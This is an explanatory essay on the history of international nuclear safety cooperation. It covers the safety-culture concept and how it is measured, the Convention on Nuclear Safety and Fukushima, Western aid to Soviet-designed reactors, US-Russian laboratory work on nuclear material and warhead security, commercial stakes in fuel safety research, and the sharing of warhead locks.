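The IAEA began offering visits by international teams to assess safety culture, and published *Examples of Safety Culture Practices* (1997). In a further report, the IAEA (1998) acknowledged that the definition was widely known but that nobody had adequately summarised or spread its practical applications. The agency later added the definition to its safety requirements. The 2016 version, which ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) reproduces, covers radiation protection and safety in general, not just nuclear plants. Other industries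 borrowed the idea too. The conference paper *From nuclear safety to railway safety culture* (2018) recommends nuclear principles to railway companies.

Governments gave part of the idea legal force in the Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994 and in force since 1996. The treaty mentions safety culture only in its preamble, but its binding articles require members to ensure that organisations involved with nuclear power plants give due priority to safety. Members must also keep the regulator effectively separate from bodies that promote nuclear power.

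Roughly every three years, each member of the convention writes a report on how it meets its obligations, and other members send written questions. Each member's delegates then present its report to a group of countries and answer further questions. The convention provides for no inspectors or fines, and the discussions are confidential, so a government that performs badly faces criticism mainly from other governments' specialists.

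National regulators adopted the idea in different ways. The American regulator, the NRC, issued a policy statement in June 2011 that encouraged plant owners to maintain a positive safety culture. Lochbaum (2014), in *NRC and Safety Culture*, complained that the statement required nothing of them. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, credits the NRC in *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (2017) with repeatedly intervening at plants where staff were afraid to raise problems. But it also cites surveys in which too many of the NRC's own employees feared reprisals.

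### Can anyone measure it?

Attitudes are harder for a regulator to test than equipment such as pumps. *Surveys of organizational culture and safety culture in nuclear power* describes an early survey at an American plant that tried a scale designed to measure safety culture. The scale did not distinguish between groups of staff whom the researchers expected to differ.

*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) describes a much larger test. In the summer of 2010, the researchers invited 6,333 randomly selected people at 63 American sites (97% of the total) to complete a survey, and received 2,876 usable responses, an average of 46 per site. Respondents rated statements from 1 to 7, including one about whether they felt able to report their own mistakes to a supervisor.

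The researchers averaged the answers at each site and compared them with 11 measures of plant performance in 2010 and 2011. The table shows some of the correlations. A negative correlation means that sites with better survey scores had fewer problems, and statistically significant results are in bold.

| Measure of performance | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | **−0.37** | **−0.27** |
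| Safety concerns reported to the NRC | −0.21 | **−0.36** |
| Inspection findings linked to wider weaknesses | **−0.39** | −0.20 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | **−0.27** | **−0.45** |
| Events caused by human error | **−0.36** | −0.22 |
| Output lost through unplanned events | −0.11 | **−0.31** |
| Workplace accidents | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Of the 22 correlations with the overall score, 13 were significant. If there had been no real relationship, we would expect about one. The relationship was modest, however. Survey scores accounted for about 14% of the variation in unplanned shutdowns in 2010 (the square of the correlation between the two). That correlation is also imprecise because it comes from only 63 sites. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.13 to −0.57.

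The study does not show that a better culture caused better performance. The 2010 performance figures included months before the survey, so staff may have given their plant a low score because it had just had several emergency shutdowns. The 2011 results avoid that problem, but a plant with long-standing faults could have had both unhappy staff in 2010 and more failures in 2011. Some of the performance measures also overlapped with what the survey was supposed to test, because NRC inspectors had linked their findings to wider weaknesses, such as poor decision-making, partly to detect problems with safety culture.

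It is also unclear which attitudes the survey measured. Morrow and colleagues divided it into nine subjects, but sites' scores for two of them, management commitment and decision-making, had a correlation of 0.93, so staff may have been expressing one general opinion of their plant. At a Spanish plant, answers from 468 workers likewise fitted a single scale better than the five dimensions proposed by the IAEA. Questions about personal responsibility were especially uninformative. Their average score was 6.54 out of 7, probably because people judge their own attitudes generously.

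Researchers have continued to develop new measures. *Development of a Nuclear Industry Safety Culture Inventory*, published by Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, drew on interviews with ten specialists and a review of earlier research, including the American study. The IAEA has also released a model that organisations can use to set goals and track progress, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture*. But regulators still have no established score below which a plant's culture is unsafe, so a survey is more useful as a reason to investigate than as a pass-or-fail test.

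### What critics object to

INSAG expected organisations to read its description of safety culture and reply, "But this is what we do already". It wrote its questions to make that reply harder to defend, but a plant can prepare good answers without changing how staff work. The definition also gives little help with difficult decisions, because people can agree that a fault deserves the attention its significance warrants and still disagree about whether it justifies closing the plant.

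Critics also worry that talk of culture shifts blame from faulty equipment to the people who have to use it, as INSAG's first account of Chernobyl did. However, the group was already calling for designs that tolerate mistakes in 1986, and it later held designers and regulators responsible too. Another problem is that investigators usually look for a poor culture after an accident, when they already know what went wrong. Unless they also examine similar organisations that had no accident, they cannot tell whether the attitudes they find were unusual.

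Japan is the hardest case for supporters of international cooperation on nuclear safety. It belonged to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, and an IAEA team reviewed its regulator in 2007, but the regulator remained part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In 2008 analysts at TEPCO, the operator of Fukushima Daiichi, calculated that the plant could be hit by a tsunami of more than 15 metres, far higher than it could withstand. The company asked for more study and did not build new defences. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament later called the 2011 accident at the plant man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and TEPCO.

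One reply is that Japan failed to follow the standard, so the accident does not show that the standard was wrong. Japan accepted part of this criticism in 2012, when it created a regulator outside the ministry. The reply is a persuasive defense of the idea of safety culture, but not of the international reviews, because other governments had been able to question Japan's reports since 1999 and had not got it to separate the regulator from the ministry.

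### Why the idea crossed borders

Countries could adopt safety culture without revealing a trade secret or applying for an export licence, while in FIDES-II, competing fuel companies would not share a test until members accepted long restrictions on data. A government could also endorse INSAG's definition without admitting that its reactors were badly designed. INSAG had presented the lessons about training and attitudes as useful for every type of reactor, so countries with no RBMKs could accept them without rebuilding anything.

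The idea also left governments in charge. The IAEA's *Basic Safety Principles for Nuclear Power Plants* says that states can receive advice but cannot give up their responsibility for safety. Governments had the same reason as WANO's members to want others' plants to be run safely, and they could adopt the standard without accepting foreign control.

The same features made safety culture easy to adopt on paper. INSAG found that Soviet regulations already contained many of the requirements of a good safety culture, but nobody enforced them.

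Governments were less willing to agree on expensive changes to equipment. After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed amending the convention to require that new reactors be designed to avoid releases causing long-term contamination, and that owners of existing reactors make improvements towards the same goal. The United States and others opposed the amendment. In February 2015 the members dropped it and adopted a legally non-binding declaration with similar aims.

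## What did American and Russian nuclear laboratories share, and why did it end?

Governments would not commit to rebuilding old reactors, but in the 1990s some Western governments paid for safety upgrades to Soviet-designed reactors in other countries. The United States also paid to protect nuclear material in Russia, and its weapons laboratories discussed warhead accidents with their Russian counterparts. These three efforts addressed different dangers, though accounts of the period often conflate them.

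| | Reactor safety aid | Material protection | Warhead safety exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | An accident at a power station | Theft of uranium or plutonium for a bomb | An accident to a warhead, or its theft |
| Main partners | Western governments and owners of Soviet-designed reactors | American laboratories and the Russian sites that held the material | American and Russian weapons laboratories |
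| Start | 1992 | 1994, between laboratories | Agreement signed in December 1994 |
| End | American work due to finish by 2005 | Mostly December 2014 | Agreement lapsed in 2005 |

### Aid to Soviet-designed reactors

The Group of Seven large industrial democracies announced a plan for Soviet-designed reactors in July 1992. *Nuclear Safety* (1994), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, counted 58 reactors in Russia and eastern Europe that did not meet international standards. Twenty-five were of the oldest designs, and 15 were RBMKs, the type at Chernobyl. The IAEA had been assessing the oldest pressurised water reactors since 1990. It later added the newer ones and the RBMKs, and had identified their main weaknesses by late 1994, according to *Programs to Improve Nuclear Power Safety Around the World*.

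American money arrived slowly. By 1994 the United States had proposed projects worth $150 million but spent about $18 million, according to AIP's *Review of Three GAO Reports on Nuclear Power, Nuclear Waste* (1994). GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2000) reports that all donors together had contributed about $1.9 billion by 2000. They paid for staff training, operating procedures, fire safety equipment, stronger regulators and changes to the reactors.

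Spread evenly over 58 reactors, $1.9 billion comes to about $33 million each, not enough to pay for a new safety design. In 1994, an American government bank guaranteed a $317 million loan for Westinghouse to fit Western technology at a single Czech plant, Temelín. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1995) reports that American officials hoped for safer reactors and more than $330 million in exports. The Austrian government and some members of Congress doubted that the reactors would be safe, and asked what the United States might owe after an accident.

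The obvious objection to reactor aid is that it makes an unsafe reactor easier to keep open. Suppose a reactor has a yearly chance *p* of a serious accident and would run for another *T* years without help. Aid reduces the yearly chance by a fraction *f*, but the owner then runs the reactor for *T*′ years. As long as the risks are small, aid lowers the total risk only if

(1 − *f*) × *p* × *T*′ < *p* × *T*, or *T*′ < *T* / (1 − *f*).

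If the upgrades halve the yearly risk of a reactor that had ten years left, but lead the owner to run it for more than twenty, they increase the total risk.

The early record supported the critics. The donors wanted to reduce the risk of accidents and encourage owners to close the most dangerous reactors. In a 1996 report, also titled *Nuclear Safety*, GAO found that none of those reactors had closed and that Armenia had restarted one. The American Department of Energy still planned to spend more on making RBMKs safer while they kept running.

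Helping was a reasonable choice if the owners would have kept the reactors running anyway, and Armenia's case suggests that some would have. Armenia closed its plant after an earthquake but reopened it during a severe electricity shortage, so refusing to help would probably not have kept it shut. Ukraine closed the last reactor at Chernobyl in 2000. Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria later closed their oldest reactors under their agreements to join the European Union. Russia had no such incentive and ran several RBMKs for decades after the aid began, so the objection to the aid is strongest there.

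### From a nuclear test to joint experiments

Contact between the weapons laboratories began with the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, when American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Science Collaboration* describes this as their first face-to-face encounter. The Soviet team worried that the measuring cables would also pick up signals that revealed secrets about the weapon, and it was hard to explain this concern without revealing secret information. The two sides agreed to filter out the high-frequency part of the signal, which they did not need for the measurement.

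Evgeny Avrorin of the weapons laboratory at Snezhinsk, in the Urals, tells that story in *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement*. It is part of *Doomed to Cooperate*, a two-volume collection of accounts by American and Russian participants. The collection's editor, Siegfried Hecker, directed Los Alamos National Laboratory at the time of the first exchanges. Its title comes from a senior Russian who said that the two countries' weapons scientists were "doomed to work on these things together", according to *Adventures in Nuclear Risks Reduction* (Toevs, 2023).

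In February 1992, less than two months after the Soviet Union dissolved, the directors of Russia's two weapons design laboratories visited Livermore and Los Alamos. Two weeks later the American directors flew to Russia. Hecker (2017) recalls that Yuli Khariton, the scientific leader of the Soviet bomb programme, was waiting for them in the cold at Sarov, a closed city that Soviet maps omitted.

The American government's first aim was to keep Russian weapons scientists from selling their skills. According to *National laboratory technical exchanges with institutions and laboratories in the newly independent states*, guidelines issued that March encouraged joint projects outside weapons work to give these scientists useful work at home. In October Los Alamos and the Sarov laboratory signed their first contract, for experiments with very strong magnetic fields and short bursts of electrical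 power, which they ran successfully in 1993. The Department of Energy allowed the work but did not fund it, and for the time being it limited the laboratories to pure science.

### Protecting uranium and plutonium

A bomb needs as little as 25 kg of highly enriched uranium or 8 kg of plutonium, and Russia had hundreds of tonnes of these materials. *Striking a Balance* (Talmadge, 2005) compares two attempts to protect them.

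The first was an agreement between governments. Early in 1992 the Pentagon, with about $10 million to spend on protecting nuclear material, began negotiating with Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy, Minatom. In September 1993 they agreed on one model project, at a fuel factory in Elektrostal, near Moscow. The project covered a production line for low-enriched uranium, which can't be used in a bomb without further enrichment. The factory also held thousands of kilograms of highly enriched uranium, but Russian negotiators repeatedly refused to include it.

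The second attempt began in April 1994, when a new under secretary of energy, Charles Curtis, told the laboratories to approach the Russians directly. Minatom approved after a weekend of telephone calls. Within six weeks Hecker was in Sarov signing six contracts. He also signed contracts with the Snezhinsk laboratory and with Moscow's Kurchatov Institute, which ran the RASPLAV core-melt tests.

By the end of the year the scientists had nearly finished a model system at Kurchatov's Building 116. The building contained a large amount of highly enriched uranium, and for several years only a broken-down fence and an unarmed night watchman had protected it from the surrounding city. The laboratories' early projects together cost less than $2 million.

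The programme was called material protection, control and accounting, and each part dealt with a different way of stealing. Fences and metal doors delayed intruders. Badge systems limited who could enter a room, and seals showed whether someone had opened a container. Measuring equipment and a computerised inventory showed staff how much material each building should hold, so they could notice if any was missing. Control and accounting mattered most against thieves on the staff. Olga Vorontsova of the Sarov laboratory says in the roundtable that an insider working for terrorists had been unthinkable in Soviet times.

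American funding rose from about $40 million in the 1995 financial year to almost $115 million in 1997. By the end of 1996 the laboratories were working at nine sites, five of which held more than a tonne each of highly enriched uranium and plutonium. The government programme had started work at 17 other sites in the mid-1990s, but most held much less material or did less sensitive work.

### Why the laboratories moved faster

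American officials negotiated from talking points that several departments had to approve, so the two governments exchanged about one significant message every few months. The scientists instead worked out a detailed plan together before each side sought its own government's approval. Hecker described the method to Talmadge as "you work your government, we'll work our government". Officials found it hard to refuse a finished plan that the people at the site already supported.

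Joint planning also helped reduce suspicion on the Russian side. Half the equipment in the first demonstration was Russian. The Russian scientists brought their country's security service into the discussions early, which made the service less likely to block the work later.

The Russian minister, Viktor Mikhailov, moved the Kurchatov demonstration to his office and showed it to hundreds of officials. His ministry, Minatom, then began asking for more cooperation.

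Officials could also set back a plan if they learned of it too soon. In 1995 the two governments decided to write a joint report for their presidents, and the Pentagon and the State Department insisted that it include the laboratories' tentative plan to protect material at four plants that assembled and dismantled warheads. The Russian scientists had not yet persuaded their own government, which removed the plan from the report. The laboratories did not regain agreement on it until the winter of 1997–98.

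Talmadge makes a good case that direct contracts were faster, but much of it rests on interviews with people who had worked in the programme, and laboratory scientists had reason to blame officials. The work also depended on those officials. The laboratories had been asking to work on material protection since early 1992, but nothing happened until Curtis agreed.

### Talking about warheads

Russia was moving and dismantling thousands of warheads, and accidents were a real danger. In December 1992, Rady Ilkaev of the Sarov laboratory led a delegation to the United States. On the sidelines of a meeting at Los Alamos, his team said some cooperation on dismantling warheads might help.

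The US government took time to answer. Meanwhile, Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, used $1 million from its own programme to start joint work. By September 1993 it had about 40 small projects under way, worth $500,000 in total. The governments signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement in December 1994, after three short rounds of negotiation.

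Much of the work concerned equipment used around warheads. The United States supplied protective gear, railway cars and tools for emergency teams. Engineers developed containers that could survive a crash or a fire. Sandia and a Moscow weapons institute each built a system to monitor stored warheads, and they then exchanged systems and tested them. Specialists also held workshops on lightning, fires near nuclear sites and the handling of damaged weapons.

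The laboratories' exchanges came closest to the weapon itself at a workshop in Sarov in June 2000. To take a warhead apart, technicians have to remove high explosive that sometimes sticks firmly to other components. Livermore specialists explained that they dissolved it with the solvent dimethyl sulfoxide. The Russians replied that the United States "has given us a gift". Either country could use the solvent without learning how the other's warheads worked.

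### What each side withheld

Vorontsova says the participants divided information into what they could share with anyone, what only American and Russian specialists could exchange, and what they could not exchange at all. Mikhailov similarly told Arkady Brish, one of his senior designers, that he could explain broad approaches but not details on a lecture tour in America.

The Americans also withheld technology. Minatom believed the Secretary of Energy had promised it fast computers, which would have helped Russia maintain its weapons without test explosions. The State and Commerce Departments prohibited the transfer, and the Russians resented this for years.

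Access to buildings caused more trouble. Russia refused to let Americans into parts of Mayak, a plutonium complex in the Urals, unless Russians could visit the equivalent parts of Hanford, its American counterpart. Russian law barred Americans from the most sensitive buildings in the weapons cities. Instead of visits, the laboratories proposed "assurances", in which Russian officials would certify the work in writing and supply technical reports, photographs and videos of the installed equipment. They reached a general agreement on this in 1995, and upgrades then began at sensitive buildings in Sarov and Snezhinsk.

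Assurances let Russia keep its secrets but gave American auditors less to check. For example, a photograph can show that a detector is in place, but not that guards respond to its alarm.

### How much did they secure?

GAO's audits give the best independent record, although they are about American spending and rely heavily on the Department of Energy's figures. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2000) reported that the department had finished security systems in 113 of the 332 buildings that needed them in Russia and other former Soviet states. The 113 buildings contained about 50 of a total 650 tonnes of nuclear material. Another report titled *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001) said that the department was improving protection for 192 tonnes, but that Russian secrecy was hindering work on several hundred more.

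By 2006 the Departments of Energy and Defense had spent more than $2.2 billion on security for nuclear material and warheads in Russia and elsewhere. The Department of Energy said it had "secured" 175 buildings. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) objected that the department counted a building as secured after limited upgrades, even when it planned more extensive ones. The two departments had also improved security at 62 warhead sites, but Russia still kept them out of two sites with vast amounts of nuclear material.

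The most recent of these audits, GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020), reviews 25 sites where the Department of Energy had worked. The department had completed many of its projects by the end of 2014. It had also rated each site on its ability to maintain the systems, in areas such as training, repairs and testing. Between GAO's 2010 audit and the last assessments, the number of high ratings rose by about half, and the number of low ratings fell by about half. But many sites still had some low ratings, and some of the early cameras had become obsolete.

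In the *Epilogue* to *Doomed to Cooperate*, Hecker points out that, despite the West's worst fears, Russia had no serious nuclear accident in its weapons complex and nobody stole a nuclear weapon. Cooperation may well have helped, but the American security systems can't be the whole explanation. In early 2000, after the years Hecker considers the most dangerous in nuclear history, more than nine-tenths of the material was still in buildings without a completed system. Russian guards must have protected much of it. Theft of small amounts might also have gone unnoticed at sites with poor inventories.

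### Why cooperation declined before 2014

Talmadge found that work on material protection had slowed by the late 1990s, at easy sites as well as sensitive ones. She blames growing control by officials in both capitals, who supervised the work more closely because its success had brought it more money. Worse relations between Washington and Moscow don't fully explain the slowdown, because a separate programme to protect the Russian navy's reactor fuel continued to do well in the same years.

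Access remained the main dispute. *Renewing the Partnership*, a report on the programme, covers this dispute in a chapter entitled "A Case Study of How Not to Maintain a Partnership". In 2003 GAO found that Russia was still refusing access to many sites. *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003) reports that, as a result, most of the Department of Energy's spending in the previous two years had gone on work other than securing buildings, such as maintaining equipment it had already installed.

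The warhead exchange lapsed in 2005, and participants still disagree about why. One reason was liability, meaning who would pay if joint work caused damage. Jerry Freedman, who managed the American side from Washington, says liability had already made contracts harder to approve by about 2003. In 2006 the Americans proposed separate documents on liability and intellectual property. The two sides spent a long time on the wording but never established a legal basis for new contracts.

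Several participants from both countries also attribute the programme's end to its expansion into more sensitive work. When the governments renewed the agreement in 2000, they added warhead dismantlement in deliberately ambiguous language. Officials then used it for projects on arms control and on verifying that Russia was dismantling its warheads. These projects came much closer to weapons secrets than the work on storage containers had, and they brought in institutes that had never worked on weapons. Robert Huelskamp of Sandia says the programme also stopped being an exchange, despite its name, because American money went to Russian laboratories but not to American ones.

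Russia's needs had also changed. Yuri Barmakov, who directed a weapons institute in Moscow, admits that curiosity and money attracted him at first, when even a modest contract was a great help. By the early 2000s his institute was better off and more interested in scientific problems, but contact with the American laboratories was already declining.

These explanations fit together fairly well. In the early 1990s Russia urgently needed money and equipment, and both sides chose subjects that revealed little. Ten years later the money mattered less to Russia and the subjects had become more sensitive, so a liability dispute they might once have worked around was enough to stop new work.

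### The breaks of 2014 and 2022

The general agreement that gave American staff legal protection in Russia expired in June 2013. Work on nuclear material continued under another treaty, and that September the two countries signed an agreement on joint nuclear research.

Russia's seizure of Crimea in early 2014 ended most of this cooperation. Both governments stopped their weapons scientists from meeting or attending each other's conferences. According to Hecker, Washington still wanted to work on security, but Moscow no longer wanted help with security at its own sites. Washington withheld approval for the joint science and nuclear energy projects that Moscow did want, and each government treated what the other wanted as a concession.

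In December 2014 Russia announced it was ending nearly all the security work. At one site the Americans had set aside $1 million to move the guards closer to the material and $300,000 for new alarm software, but Russia never signed the contracts. At another, several kilometres of fencing, towers and sensors were incomplete, and the American team could not find out whether anyone finished them.

The US Congress made cooperation harder to resume. Since the 2015 fiscal year, it has largely banned the Department of Energy from funding such work in Russia. The Secretary of Energy can waive the ban, but no secretary had done so by the time of GAO's 2020 audit. From 2017, a waiver also required an urgent nuclear threat in Russia and the agreement of two other secretaries.

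A little cooperation survived under old contracts. American specialists kept helping Russia's civilian nuclear regulator with 11 regulations, on subjects like the security of material in transit. But as of 2020, most of the Americans' latest direct assessments of the sites dated from 2014 or earlier. Outside experts told GAO that Russia had probably kept up its defences against intruders but was unlikely to be doing enough about theft by staff at the sites. Russian officials declined to be interviewed, so GAO could not verify that opinion.

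Reactor safety research largely continued after the break of 2014. Russia joined the NEA in 2013 and stayed a member until the OECD's governments suspended it in 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The NEA's other members then lost access to the MIR reactor, where researchers could test fuel under irradiation, only four years after Halden closed. They also lost PSB-VVER, a test loop that reproduces the cooling circuit of a large Soviet-designed pressurised water reactor. Ukraine, the Czech Republic and Bulgaria run reactors of that type, so the loss affects their regulators, who have to judge the reactors' safety without Russian help.

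## Did nuclear safety research stay separate from commercial and military advantage?

Most reactor safety research never had much military value, and the military value of accident data was not why the NEA's members lost access to Russian test facilities. It was much harder to keep commercial advantage out of safety research, and the members made little effort to do so in fuel research.

### What a bomb programme could learn

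To build a nuclear weapon, a country has to obtain highly enriched uranium or plutonium and design a device that releases its energy before it blows itself apart. Research on coolant loss helps with neither task. A weapon's chain reaction runs entirely on neutrons released almost instantly, and it ends in about a millionth of a second. The LOFT test lasted about a minute, and the safety codes that teams checked against it model steam and water, which a weapon doesn't contain.

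Corium research is almost as remote from weapons work. Studying every accident data set in the NEA Data Bank would not give a government the material for a bomb.

Some of the institutions that produced reactor safety data also had ties to nuclear weapons. Sandia works on American warheads, and the Kurchatov Institute, the home of RASPLAV, began as the laboratory of the Soviet bomb programme. Foreign partners could work with both because research on melting cores and bursting vessels was so far removed from the institutions' secret work.

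There are exceptions, and reprocessing is the clearest, because obtaining plutonium is one of the hardest jobs in a weapons programme.

Some fuel and materials data also have military uses. Knowing how metals and fuel withstand years of neutron bombardment helps anyone who designs a reactor, including one for a submarine or for making plutonium. However, power companies want fuel that can stay in a reactor for a long time, and long irradiation makes fuel a poor material for weapons. It builds up heavier isotopes of plutonium, which make a weapon harder to design, though not impossible. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency lists resistance to proliferation among the reasons for leaving fuel in future reactors longer.

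Naval reactors are a less obvious exception. Pumps are noisy, so a submarine is harder to detect if its coolant can circulate without them. The teams at PKL and LSTF studied this natural circulation for power stations, but a naval designer could use the same measurements to check a computer code. The benefit is probably modest, since naval cores differ from those of power stations, ships roll, and the established nuclear navies have their own test reactors. A country building its first nuclear submarine would have more to gain.

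### How a cladding test makes money

Suppose a regulator limits fuel burn-up to 50 MWd per kilogram because nobody has tested the cladding at higher burn-up under accident conditions. A joint project then tests rods at 60 MWd per kilogram. If the cladding fails early, the regulator has a reason to keep or tighten the limit. If it holds, the regulator can defend a limit of 60.

Operators can turn the higher limit into savings. The mass of fuel a reactor uses in a year is

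*M* = *Q* / *B*,

where *Q* is the heat it produces and *B* is the burn-up. A reactor that produces 3,000 MW of heat for 90% of the year generates about 986,000 MWd. It needs 19.7 tonnes of fuel at the old limit and 16.4 tonnes at the new one. The operator has to buy more highly enriched uranium to reach the higher burn-up, which cancels part of the saving, but it may also be able to refuel less often.

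Data on cladding can also support a power uprate, which is an increase in a plant's output. A 1,000 MW plant that gains 5% and runs for 90% of the year produces about 394,000 more megawatt-hours annually, worth almost $20 million at an assumed price of $50 each. Membership of an average joint project cost about €36,000 a year. The operator also needs other evidence, and often new equipment, but membership could pay for itself even if the project contributed only a small part of the case for the uprate.

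Operators' commercial plans created many of the questions that safety researchers then had to answer. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency calls power uprates "means to improve plant economic performance" and says that higher burn-up improves it further. It also says that more power increases decay heat, corrosion and vibration, and that longer use of the fuel lets hydrogen build up in the cladding and make it brittle. The agency describes its fuel projects as a response to these pressures.

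The Studsvik project on cladding shows how closely safety and commercial aims fit together. Its members wanted to understand why fuel pellets crack the tubes around them when the power changes. This cracking also limits how quickly an operator can raise and lower a reactor's output, which matters more as wind and solar make the electricity supply less steady. In the project's second phase, researchers added modern cladding materials and new types of pellet, including some that fuel companies hoped to sell.

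Industry values joint safety research projects partly for their commercial benefits. In the Nuclear Energy Agency's 2024 summary of its joint projects, Jean Smith of the industry research body EPRI says they help its members "accelerate deployment of technology". The agency suggests that projects that make licensing easier could attract more money from companies. Its director-general, William Magwood, says much can be done together "even in a competitive environment".

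Gains that all members share give each of them little advantage over the others, which is a reason not to call this a failure of separation. If every fuel company learns that zirconium tubes can safely last longer, all of them can sell longer-lasting fuel. This helps explain why competitors joined. But members don't gain equally, because a company whose alloy is already close to the new limit profits sooner than one whose alloy corrodes early. Companies outside the project also have to wait for the data. The tests can also reveal a product's weaknesses. Halden found that very heavily used fuel breaks into pieces, which was useful for regulators to know but unwelcome to anyone hoping to sell fuel for such heavy use.

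Commercial gains from safety research can also affect safety. If research proves that a reactor has a larger safety margin than assumed, and the operator uses all of the extra margin to raise power, the regulator knows more about the plant but the fuel runs closer to failure. Whether the public is safer then depends on how much of the margin the regulator lets the operator use.

### Dragon and Eurochemic

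Two of the NEA's first three ventures were meant to build an industry. One was Dragon, the first experimental high-temperature gas-cooled reactor, at Winfrith in southern England. The other was Eurochemic, a fuel reprocessing company in Belgium. Both worked technically, but their members let them close in the mid-1970s.

Twelve countries took part in the Dragon reactor project, some through the European Communities, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Dragon Project*. The reactor's fuel was tiny ceramic-coated spheres pressed into graphite, and helium cooled it. Supporters expected such reactors to be both safer and cheaper to run. The reactor operated from 1966 to 1975 and produced 20 MW of heat, and the project cost £47.3 million. Its members used it to test fuel and materials for their own programmes, such as the German pebble-bed reactor that Simon mentions in a paper on Dragon's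 design.

The Dragon project ended because Britain, its host, chose other reactors and nobody else would pay the difference. Tony Benn, Britain's energy secretary, described the negotiations in a letter printed in Hansard (1976), the record of Parliament. In July 1974 his government had decided it could not afford substantial work on high-temperature reactors alongside three other types. Dragon's board asked for a five-year extension in April 1975, when Britain, the largest contributor, was still reviewing its policy and inflation was using up the project's money. British industry, electricity boards and unions all advised that the benefit to Britain no longer justified the cost.

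Britain then offered to keep paying its existing share until June 1976 while the partners looked for a new arrangement, and later accepted a German proposal to continue until that December. The partners formally rejected the plan. Benn, defending his own decision, concluded that none of them would pay substantially more in the longer term, although some had a greater interest in the reactor than Britain did.

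In a Commons exchange in Hansard (1975), Benn said that any country was "bound to settle upon a particular reactor system". That explains Dragon's closure better than rivalry does. Dragon had competitors, and Shaw's history of the project, *Europe's Nuclear Power Experiment*, devotes a chapter to them, but Britain had stopped planning to buy a reactor of Dragon's type and was not trying to beat a German or American product. In the same exchange, the opposition MP Patrick Jenkin warned that partners would no longer trust Britain to host large projects such as JET, a planned European fusion machine, but by early 1978 the partners had agreed to build JET in Britain.

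Commercial rivalry did more damage at Eurochemic. Thirteen governments founded the company to develop reprocessing together, and hoped it would become the basis of a European industry. It opened its plant in 1966, but then had to compete for fuel with national plants, including some that belonged to its own members, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *History of the Eurochemic Company, 1956-1990* (1996).

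Goldschmidt (1978), in *International Co-operation in the Nuclear Field Past, Present and Prospects*, gives three reasons for Eurochemic's economic failure. He had been director of international relations at the French atomic energy commission, so he knew the company as a shareholder with plants of its own would. First, the Eurochemic plant could process 100 tonnes a year, which was too much for an experiment and too little to be profitable. Second, it operated for much of its life in a depressed market. Third, the company's rules did not oblige shareholders to cover rising construction costs and annual losses, and those who refused to pay still received the technical information.

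The largest players, Britain, France and West Germany, formed their own group, United Reprocessors, in 1971 to avoid building more plants than the market needed. Eurochemic stopped reprocessing a few years later. Several of its members wanted to make their own money from the technology they had learned together. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *EUROCHEMIC 1956-90* praises the company as a training ground for specialists but says it could not promote a joint industrial policy.

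Halden, the third early venture, outlasted Dragon and Eurochemic by more than forty years. Goldschmidt notes that its members paid only the running costs of the reactor. They could each use its test results whatever reactor or supplier they had chosen, while Dragon needed its members to keep wanting the same reactor and Eurochemic needed them to keep wanting the same factory. In these cases, joint testing required less agreement about the future than joint industry did. Three cases don't establish a general rule, however, and Urenco shows that countries can share even enrichment for decades if they own the business together and divide the profits.

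### Locks on warheads

Some safety technology is built into weapons. A permissive action link, for example, is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a warhead without the right code. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons assigned to NATO forces in Europe, where he feared someone might seize or fire one without permission. The United States also had an interest in the Soviet Union using them, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans.

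In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, examines when states give rivals this kind of help. One common explanation is political, since a government may fear that helping will expose its own secrets or make a rival's arsenal more useful. Ding argues that the complexity of the technology also matters. If it is simple, one country can pass on the general idea and the other can build its own version. Complex technology also requires know-how that engineers find hard to write down, so specialists from both countries have to work together for a long time, which they will do only if they trust one another.

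The table sets out four American decisions on which his argument can be tested.

| Partner | Technology | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, early 1960s | The first permissive action links | American officials disclosed the basic idea |
| Russia, 1990s | Warhead storage, transport and monitoring | The weapons laboratories worked together for about a decade |
| China, 1990s | Permissive action links | The United States declined to share them |
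| Pakistan, after 2001 | Permissive action links and equipment for guarding sites | The United States withheld the locks but supplied other equipment |

The Soviet case fits well. An early permissive action link was essentially a combination lock, so explaining its purpose gave away little about the warhead. Later links were harder to share for technical rather than diplomatic reasons. Engineers built them deep into the weapon so that a thief could not bypass them, and explaining how one worked would have meant explaining the circuits around it. It is harder to show that the American disclosure changed any Soviet weapon, because Moscow had its own reasons for keeping tight control.

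The Russian case supports Ding's point about trust, since the laboratories' joint planning got equipment into sensitive sites when formal negotiations had not. But trust was not enough to sustain the warhead exchange, which a liability dispute and the move into more sensitive subjects ended in 2005 while the scientists still trusted one another. The Livermore specialists' advice about a solvent for stuck explosives fits the other half of Ding's argument, because the Russians needed only the name of the chemical and the method.

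China and Pakistan are weaker tests of Ding's argument. Chinese and American specialists had fewer ties than the Russians and Americans, as the argument requires, but American officials also feared that China would learn about American warheads from the locks. Either reason could have been enough to prevent cooperation. With Pakistan there were legal obstacles too, and Pakistani officials suspected that American locks might contain a hidden switch to disable their weapons, a suspicion that trust between scientists might not have removed.

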